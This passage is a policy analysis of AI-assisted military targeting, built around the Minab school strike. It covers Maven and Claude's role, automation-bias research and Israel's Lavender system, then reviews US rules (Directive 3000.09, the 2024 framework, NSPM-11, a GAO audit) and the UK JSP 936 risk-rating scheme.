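Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this use of Claude helped the command generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, more than twice the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

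The work on a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, was less rushed than it sounds because buildings don't move and officials had been preparing possible targets in Iran for years. They had less time for the hundreds of locations they reportedly added in the last weeks before the war (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post).

### What investigators and reporters have found

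The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The first missile hit when teachers had just begun sending the children home because of the war. A teacher who survived said the second hit less than a minute later. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, which the local prosecutor later corrected to 156, so the toll is probably close to Airwars' count.

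The missiles were almost certainly American. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, which only the United States was firing in the war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. The U.S. government has not formally accepted responsibility.

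The missiles also hit their intended targets. A fact-finding mission of three independent experts, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also hit 12 other structures in the military compound, which suggests that the planners treated the school as part of the base.

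The school had not been a military site for about ten years. Satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Only unnamed officials have explained how the school got onto the target list. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Both accounts could be true if people left a wrong label in the database and the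 software passed it on.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, and Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

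In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target reckless, not merely negligent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

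The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images and missile fragments, but the American government did not answer any of its three letters. Outside experts with only this evidence can establish what the missiles hit but not what Maven displayed to the staff. The experts who studied the Patriot shootdowns might have been able to get that kind of information.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Palantir may be right in a narrow sense, because software that ranks a site using a wrong record could be working as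 designed.

### Five ways the process could have failed

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, an intelligence employee marked the building as a school in 2019 but nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency was late in moving from its old target database to a new one. The edit history of the building's database record would show what the record contained on 28 February and when anyone last checked it.

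People make this mistake without AI too. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had picked the wrong building and that the databases meant to catch such errors were out of date.

The UN mission concluded that the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, planners had a recent reason to attack, and the old label was only part of the cause. The target file should contain any report about the commander, with its date.

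Maven may also have made a bad recommendation. Perhaps it had the 2019 note but failed to use it, or gave a ten-year-old label the same weight as a fresh one. Investigators could run the same version of the software on the same data, then correct the record and run it again. The data was at fault if the correction takes the school off the list, and the software was at fault if the school stays on it. If a language model did the ranking, they would need to repeat each run many times. No published account suggests that Claude invented the target.

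A lack of time to check could plausibly explain errors in the target list as a whole. If comparing old and new images takes two hours per site, checking 1,000 sites takes 2,000 hours, or a day's work for 250 analysts. This explanation is less convincing for the school, which had been there for years before the United States chose when to start the war. A hurried review in February would not explain why earlier, slower reviews also missed the playground. Time stamps would show how long anyone spent on the file.

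Automation bias is harder to prove, since a high approval rate may only mean that the recommendations are good. Better evidence would be whether staff opened the underlying images before approving a target, and whether they questioned Maven's targets less often than those their colleagues proposed. Investigators should look particularly at staff who had plenty of time, because a hurried officer may skip a check without trusting the machine.

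The last possibility is that warnings existed but did not reach the right person, or reached someone who dismissed them. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

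CNN's account does not fit easily with the idea that staff trusted computers too much, since they apparently overrode one. They may have accepted the software's suggestions and dismissed its doubts, which would be a worse habit than consistently trusting or distrusting it. Who is to blame depends largely on how common the alerts were. If 900 of the 1,000 targets carried one, staff could learn very little about the school from its alert, and the designers share the blame. If only 20 did, somebody should have had time to look at them all.

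### Experiments on automation bias

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports the experiment closest to a decision to kill. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, identified one from memory and decided whether to fire. They then received a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%. The task was hard by design, which gave participants good reason to doubt their memories but not to trust the robot.

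In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course for targeting staff could therefore do more harm than good, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training.

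When targeting software is more reliable, each of its errors can do more damage. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match weapons to targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the aid recommended a decision, its errors did more damage if it was right 80% of the time. Better software can still lead to fewer mistakes overall. If an aid is wrong 10% of the time and people catch half the errors, 5% of its recommendations lead to a mistake. If it is wrong 1% of the time and people catch only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% of its recommendations do.

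None of these experiments tested experienced targeting staff in a real command centre, with colleagues, lawyers and hours to think. Professionals might do much better than volunteers, or they might do worse, because they can be trained to trust the system, as the Army trained its Patriot crews, and can have a commander waiting for a target list. An armed force that owns Maven could find out by running such an experiment on its own staff.

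### Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza produced an earlier dispute about recommended targets. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. At one stage the system had marked up to 37,000 people. The sources said the army approved the system after checking a sample by hand and finding it right about 90% of the time. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

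If those figures are correct, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of these errors. The Israeli military denies the account and says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine the results independently. Neither side has released the sample behind the 90% figure, so outsiders cannot check the figure or find out whom the army counted as a militant.

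The Minab error would have been easier to catch than wrongly identifying a man as a member of Hamas. An analyst could have recognised the school from a recent satellite image, and twenty seconds might be enough to notice a playground. No picture shows a man's membership of Hamas, so an analyst has to review the intelligence on him, which takes longer than twenty seconds.

### The case for such systems

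Speed can save lives when a target is about to fire. If Maven helps an army destroy a missile launcher ten minutes sooner, people in the city the launcher was aimed at may survive. Speed matters less when the target is a building. An army may want to hit many bases on the first day, before the enemy can empty them, but it can prepare the list of targets months ahead.

A stronger argument is that software can keep up with every image, file and map of thousands of sites, and no analyst can. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times, according to The Decoder, that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a comparison would probably have flagged the Minab school. If the program flagged 5% of 13,000 targets, analysts would have 650 to examine, which is manageable over 38 days. The comparison would be less reliable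 where public maps are poor, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a person would still have to check.

These systems may therefore reduce civilian harm overall, even if one of them contributed to the deaths in Minab, but nobody has published measurements that would show this. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from one school among 13,000 strikes, because they don't know how many other strikes hit the wrong place. Comparing civilian deaths per strike with those in earlier wars would not help much either, because the wars differ in targets, weapons and terrain.

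A fair test would use archived sites whose identity is now certain, including schools and clinics near bases. One group of staff would choose targets with Maven, and a similar group would choose without it under the same deadline. The testers would then count the civilian sites each group approved. Suppose staff without Maven wrongly approve 1% of sites and Maven halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need to judge about 4,700 sites, which is a lot of work but less than a single campaign requires.

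### Why decision support is hard to rate

Officials often rate decision support as less dangerous than an autonomous weapon, because a person formally decides. The person does nothing to limit the severity of a mistake. A missile kills the same number of children whether a program or an officer selected the school. What the officer can do is make a mistake less likely, by catching errors. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that people catch, the share of recommendations that lead to a wrongful strike is

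*e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose an AI targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. If staff catch 90% of the errors, one wrongful strike goes ahead. If they catch only 10%, nine do. In the second case the human decision adds little safety, and the system deserves nearly the same rating as a weapon that fires without human approval. It may deserve a worse one, because a target list can cover a thousand attacks while a single drone carries out one.

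Nobody has published *c* for Maven. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They are right, but an official needs a number, which testers could get by planting known civilian sites in practice target lists. If staff caught all of 60 planted sites, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their miss rate at about 5%, with 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to lists of that length and staff working at that speed.

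The stricter rating could apply only to software that nominates or ranks things to attack, rather than to all decision support. Armies also plan with maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts, and reviewers would be overwhelmed if each needed the scrutiny of an armed drone. The official could lower the rating once tests show that people catch most of the software's errors. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) proposes that allied governments agree which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate such systems. For fixed targets, one candidate is the judgement that the file's description of a building is still correct. An official could require a named person to make that judgement from a recent image, and have the software keep the building off the target list until that person has done so.

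## American categories of restricted use and the 2026 audit

American officials have mostly restricted military AI by naming categories of use in advance and attaching extra requirements to them. This lets an official sort a project quickly, often from a short description, but a dangerous project that fits none of the categories gets only the ordinary checks. The Pentagon's main rule on AI weapons almost certainly does not cover the Maven Smart System, because that system doesn't fire anything. The Pentagon's current categories for weapons date from 2023, and the White House added categories for other national-security uses in October 2024. By December 2026 the weapons categories probably still applied, but the others apparently did not.

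### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that had never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

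A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent to destroy the column on a certain bridge is semi-autonomous, and one sent to destroy any T-72 it finds is autonomous.

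Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Some examples show where the lines fall:

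| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts for missile launchers along a road | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun on a crewed ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
| Gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for defensive weapons covers only objects |
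| Jammer that automatically disables enemy drones' radios | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | No | It is not a weapon system |

For the launcher-hunting drone, the developers would first have to show that the design confines each attack to the time and area the commander intended, and that the drone will break off or ask an operator if it cannot stay within them. They would also have to account for the risk to lorries and other non-targets, plan tests that include enemy countermeasures, and complete a preliminary legal review. At the second review, the officials check that the drone has performed well enough in realistic tests, that operators understand its controls and limits, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring the data and surroundings for changes that could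 make it fail.

An approval covers only the use that the officials reviewed. The drone needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. An army with approval to use the drone in empty desert would need a new review before sending it to a city. This is a good feature because it combines a category with a judgement about the particular case. It is less clear whether routine retraining counts as a substantial change, although it can alter the drone's errors as much as a new location can.

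The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. A fixed number would be hard to defend, because an error rate that is tolerable over an empty sea would be unacceptable over a motorway. But without one, two sets of reviewers could follow the rules and still accept very different risks to civilians.

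### Exemptions and waivers

The exemption for supervised defences would cover a weapon much like Patriot in automatic mode. The exemption is sensible if the weapon shoots only at missiles, but in 2003 Patriot's targets included two crewed aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, so the exemption removes only the scrutiny of senior officials, who might have asked what else was flying nearby.

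The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would be a harder case. Its operators reportedly chose the petrol station, and the software was to choose the exact target there. An American developer could argue that the propane tanks at one petrol station are a specific group that a person has selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt. A reviewer could reply that the person selected only a place and left the software to select the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, but favoured updating the definitions over replacing them.

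The department also left cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and mines outside the directive. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Because unarmed vehicles are excluded, the directive doesn't cover an unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery, even though its mistakes can also kill people.

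The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a loophole. The group also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review, which it had created seven years earlier. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or developers had kept their designs within the exemptions. Either way, outsiders had no decisions from which to learn how strict the reviewers would be.

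The 2023 revision made the procedure clearer. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon had stiffened its requirements in some ways but had also given developers a road map for getting autonomous weapons approved. A new working group advises developers on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers might raise. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces can join the group, which excludes academics and engineers from industry.

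### The 2024 framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national-security systems at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments. It left weapons to Directive 3000.09.

President Biden's White House prohibited nine kinds of use. Some of these bans applied however well the software worked, such as the ban on tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Others had exceptions for agencies that took precautions. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to identify whether civilians were present, only if trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system for that use. No agency could remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

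The rule on casualty estimates is the most relevant to the Minab strike, and it was apparently still in force that day. It would have applied if software had estimated who was in the buildings. If the software only ranked sites from a database that labelled the school a military facility, the rule might not have applied, because nobody had used the software to check for civilians.

The second category, high-impact uses, was broader. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to safety or civil rights. The White House listed activities that agencies had to presume were high-impact:

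- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty or job
- identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI as the only means

An American system that worked the way the Israeli officers described Lavender would have fallen under the first of these. Ranking buildings to bomb wasn't on the list, but it probably met the general definition.

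A third category covered decisions about federal staff, such as hiring and promotion. Agencies had to consult the workforce about AI used in these decisions, tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them, and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human.

AI lie detection could have fallen into all three categories. The White House prohibited software that infers a person's emotional state, except for "a lawful and justified reason". The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency could have argued that vetting was such a reason. But software that labelled an employee an insider threat would still have been high-impact, and the employee would still have had the extra protections for staff. Overlapping categories make it harder for a project to escape scrutiny through a single exception.

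### The required safeguards

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write an assessment of its purpose, data, expected benefits and possible failure modes. It had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency could not use the system. The makers of a lie detector would have struggled at this stage, because the agency had to document whether the data suited the task and how it would measure errors.

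The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting, train operators in how it fails, take steps against automation bias and keep monitoring the system in use. Someone not directly involved in development had to evaluate it for the planned use, but only "to the extent practicable", and that person could be an official of the same agency. The White House asked oversight officials to consider feedback from academics and companies, which is much weaker than giving these outsiders a part in the decision.

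An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would increase risks to safety or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing for the specific system, tell the department's head within three days, and review all waivers annually. The Pentagon also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

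The main weakness was that each agency categorized its own projects. A team that described its targeting software as a search tool might avoid every safeguard unless someone outside the team looked at what officers did with the results. Departments could add their own categories and had to publish lists of them, with secret annexes if necessary.

### What is in force in December 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the Pentagon's priorities more than its categories of restricted use. According to the GAO, it put the department on a wartime footing and set new timelines for AI development. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also asked for models without suppliers' limits on lawful military use, the demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute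 with Anthropic.

Hegseth left Directive 3000.09 and the department's 2020 ethics principles in place. It is unclear whether his board could waive the directive's senior review. The review is Pentagon policy rather than law, but it has its own waiver procedure.

Thirty days is enough to test some uses. If testers can give a model 100 realistic, independent cases a day and it makes no mistakes, then by the rule of three the upper limit on its error rate is 0.1% after a month. If an officer has to work through each case with the model and the testers manage only five a day, the limit is 2%, and by then there may be a newer model. The 30-day target is for making models available, so a unit could still use a new model to draft letters immediately and wait for more evidence before asking it about military targets.

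The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded and replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". Biden's officials had written the 2024 framework to carry out that memorandum, so the framework was apparently rescinded too, including its casualty-estimate rule, list of high-impact uses and limits on waivers.

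Trump's memorandum forbids national-security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. It also requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as able "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition is useful to testers because it can only be applied to a stated task and setting. But the memorandum does not list any uses that need more testing than others.

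Such a list may return. The White House ordered a new governance policy for AI in national-security systems within 90 days, and wanted it to resemble, as far as appropriate, the rules for civilian agencies, which already include a "high-impact" category. It also ordered a classified annex and, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national-security AI. Any of these could restore parts of the old framework, perhaps in secret.

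The Pentagon was due to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and must now review it every year. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, though developers may delay difficult cases if they expect looser rules next year.

The privacy group EPIC said the memorandum removes guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That seems a fair description, even though the memorandum still requires testing.

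The defence act for fiscal year 2026, meanwhile, orders the Pentagon to form a team from across the department to assess and oversee AI models. The team could give officials the comparable test results they badly need, but it would have to record those results by use as well as by model.

### The audit of October 2026

The GAO's audit is the best public evidence of how the Pentagon applies its own rules. It covers Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

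CDAO officials told the auditors that the true number of use cases was probably higher than the 378 they had counted from the available data, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, satellite mapping and weapons of mass destruction. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey took place between June and August 2025, so the answers predate Hegseth's strategy, although the auditors updated their case summaries until March 2026.

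Four of the ten respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's six tenets for Responsible AI. Their systems may have had other requirements, such as processing speed, but testers may have had no standard for safety or trustworthiness to test them against.

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Those four offices may have looked carefully and found none, or they may not have looked. Nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

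Some respondents reported practical difficulties. The Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much of its sensitive work presumably takes place. The Air Force complained that suppliers of proprietary models gave it too little information about the models' data and algorithms.

### The council and the empty posts

The Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from 2021, is the department's permanent forum for staff who deal with these problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out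 what others had done.

The council now meets again, but it still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet. The GAO warned that the council could lapse again. The council matters for finding unsafe uses because a fault in one service's software may also exist in another's. If the Navy discovers that a recogniser fails in fog, the Army needs to know before using the same recogniser in fog.

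The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had ten approved posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. In August 2025 the office had stopped reporting to the deputy secretary of defense and started reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. Three people could not review 378 use cases closely. If each review took two weeks of one person's time, the three would need about five years.

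The shortage helps explain the slow progress on the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete. The shortage is probably not the whole explanation, since the services do most of the work themselves.

The GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email, but both remain open, and the GAO gave no date for their completion. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. They had reason to doubt that agreement alone would be enough, because the department had partly agreed to an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, but by September 2025 it had given the GAO no new information for about a year.

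Both recommendations are sensible but rather modest. Neither would make the four offices write requirements, or make the other three find out whether anyone would monitor their systems.

### What a sample of ten can support

The GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the department. It did not draw them at random from the 378, and took one from each organisation regardless of how many that organisation had. The remaining projects may be worse than these ten if the organisations put forward ones they were proud of, or better if they put forward difficult ones.

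Even a random sample of ten cases would leave a wide margin of error. If four of the ten lacked matching requirements, the 95% confidence interval for the whole department would run from about 12% to 74%, or roughly 45 to 280 cases. To estimate the share within ten percentage points, the auditors would need a random sample of about 77.

Small samples are even worse for finding rare dangers. If 19 of the 378 uses (5%) were seriously unsafe, a random sample of ten would miss all 19 about 59% of the time. Auditors who want to find the worst uses should start with software that can contribute to an attack and examine every such case, rather than sample at random.

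The survey shows that the gaps exist. Three offices could not say whether anyone would monitor their systems, and even one such office is enough to disprove a claim that the department monitors all its AI. But the offices' answers are about paperwork and plans, so they don't show how well the systems work. A system might work very well with no matching requirements, or label lorries as missile launchers despite having a full set.

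### What an inventory has to record

To find unsafe uses of AI, an official needs a list of the software the armed forces are using that can be searched by what the software does, where it is used, and what happens when it is wrong. A count of 378 shows only how much there is to review.

Suppose a tester discovers that an image recogniser mistakes ambulances for military lorries at dusk. A useful inventory would let her find every unit that has that version of the recogniser, including those that received it inside a supplier's larger product. It would also show which units use it to sort photographs and which use it to nominate targets, so she could warn the second group the same day. If the entries contained only project names and budgets, she would have to ask every unit whether it has the recogniser and how it uses it.

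Each entry would need to list the model version and supplier, the task, the operational design domain, the worst harm the software could contribute to, the known failure modes, and the test results with their dates and conditions. It should also name the person who can stop the use and record how often human checkers caught planted errors. Entries should include incidents and near misses because the Patriot units that had seen false tracks before March 2003 had no reliable way to tell other Patriot units about them.

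The 2024 framework required an annual inventory, but only of high-impact uses. Agencies had to describe each use, including its purpose, benefits and risks, and how they managed those risks. The inventory would have been a fair start, but it would have lacked the version numbers and test results that the tester in the example needs. It would also have missed any dangerous project that an agency had failed to classify as high-impact.

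The Pentagon's current list appears to be incomplete. Nothing public suggests that it records failure modes or test results, and the survey answers suggest that some offices could not supply them. The GAO noted in an earlier audit that the Defense Department is also exempt from the requirement that federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders have no entries to check. A legal requirement would not guarantee complete entries. In an earlier GAO review, twenty civilian agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and some of their entries were incomplete.

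The department has good reason to keep much of its inventory secret, since an enemy who learns that a recogniser fails at dusk could attack then. But it could show the full list to outside experts with security clearances. It could also publish how many uses can contribute to an attack and how many of those it has tested in the past year, since neither number would help an enemy much.

### Lessons from AI purchases

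The Defense Department also loses information when it buys AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, and officials explained that their policies did not require it. The agencies were therefore not ready to contribute to a shared online collection that the White House budget office wanted agencies to use.

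Useful lessons would include which contract terms gave an agency the right to test a model or obtain data about it. The opacity of models that the Air Force complained about is partly a contract problem. If one office negotiates access to a supplier's test results, other offices should be able to copy the clause, but at present they may never hear about it.

The auditors also found that companies sometimes brought AI to agencies that had not asked for any specific AI capability. Agencies can discover useful products this way, but the supplier may have demonstrated the software before anyone in government has decided what it must do and how often it may fail. An official could fix this by writing the requirement before the trial begins, even if the product inspired that requirement.

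The Defense Department agreed to change its policy to require officials to collect such lessons. The most valuable lessons about unsafe uses would come from failed purchases, but officials and suppliers both have reasons not to record those failures.

### The case for speed and the case for testing

Trump's White House argues that earlier administrations slowed AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors developed and used it with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, which would spare civilians. If that is right, every month of delay in deploying a good system harms people whom nobody will ever identify, and review boards seldom get blamed for the resulting deaths.

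Testing can also speed up adoption. The Pentagon's 2022 plan justified Responsible AI on the grounds that people adopt systems faster when they trust them. The Patriot shootdowns support this, because better testing before the war might have saved three men's lives and kept the system in use until the war ended.

Suppose a program that warns troops of approaching drones would save two soldiers a month, and thorough testing would take two months. Waiting for the tests would mean four more deaths. If there is a one in 20 chance that the program has a fault that testing would find, but that would otherwise kill 40 people before anyone noticed, skipping the tests would cause two deaths on average, so the army should field the program now. If the chance is one in five, skipping them would cause eight, and the army should wait.

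Nobody knows that chance before testing, and the people who want the program will tend to guess low. Hegseth's strategy and the 2024 framework both work badly if officials apply them mechanically. A single 30-day target is too slow for a program that formats reports and too fast for one that nominates targets. A full set of safeguards may be excessive for a warning system that can only sound an alarm, even if it is technically high-impact.

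The army could start with a small pilot of the drone warning program instead of fielding it everywhere or waiting. A pilot could save some soldiers while producing the missing evidence, and the 2024 framework encouraged pilots and limited releases with strong monitoring. Outside testers can also sometimes work quickly, as they did in the Pentagon's crowd testing of medical chatbots. Neither pilots nor quick outside testing would suit a weapon whose first serious error could destroy a school.

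Hegseth's board could also waive requirements while preserving the evidence. For example, it could let a unit have a recogniser this month without the usual tests at dusk, but record which tests it skipped, forbid flights at dusk and set a date for testers to complete the skipped tests.

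## The British case-by-case risk rating

Under JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, staff must give each use case a risk rating, which determines how senior the approver must be. The ministry has nothing like the American category lists. It issued version 1.1 of the directive in November 2024 and undertook to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

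### Why the ministry has no list

According to the Ministry of Defence, whether an AI system complies with its policies depends on how the system does something rather than what it does. A team could deliver the same idea well or badly, depending on choices made at any point in the system's life. The ministry concludes that it cannot list acceptable and unacceptable systems.

This is a good argument against a list of acceptable systems. An official who approved "drones that hunt missile launchers" as a class would approve the careless designs along with the careful ones. The argument is weaker against a list of unacceptable systems, because it then requires every concept to have at least one good version. The ministry accepts that a concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of safe delivery, but thinks it much more likely that a team could deliver a given concept safely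 by following the directive. That is probably true of most projects, but one hopeless concept is enough to start a list, and screening staff with AI lie detectors looks like one.

The ministry relies heavily on human control. It expects that a team could modify any system, or the larger system around it, until people had meaningful control over what it does. This helps when software acts too fast or operates with too little supervision, but not when the person has no way to judge whether its output is right. For example, a vetting officer could have full power to overrule a lie detector but be unable to tell which of its verdicts are wrong.

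In practice the ministry does sort systems by what they do. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools from the directive, and gives "special attention" to novel or contentious uses and to AI in kinetic effects (physical force, such as a missile strike). These lists affect how closely officials look at a project rather than what they decide. The directive also forbids AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk, but it leaves each team to judge whether this applies to its own project.

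### How a project gets its rating

A team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, and again whenever a change in the project's scope or outputs alters the risk. The team must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of an attack, and judge the effect on each group. The assessment must also cover who is responsible for the system, whether the people involved understand it, whether it is biased, and whether it works reliably and resists attack.

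The team then assesses impact and likelihood together to get one of five ratings:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or agency that runs the project, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
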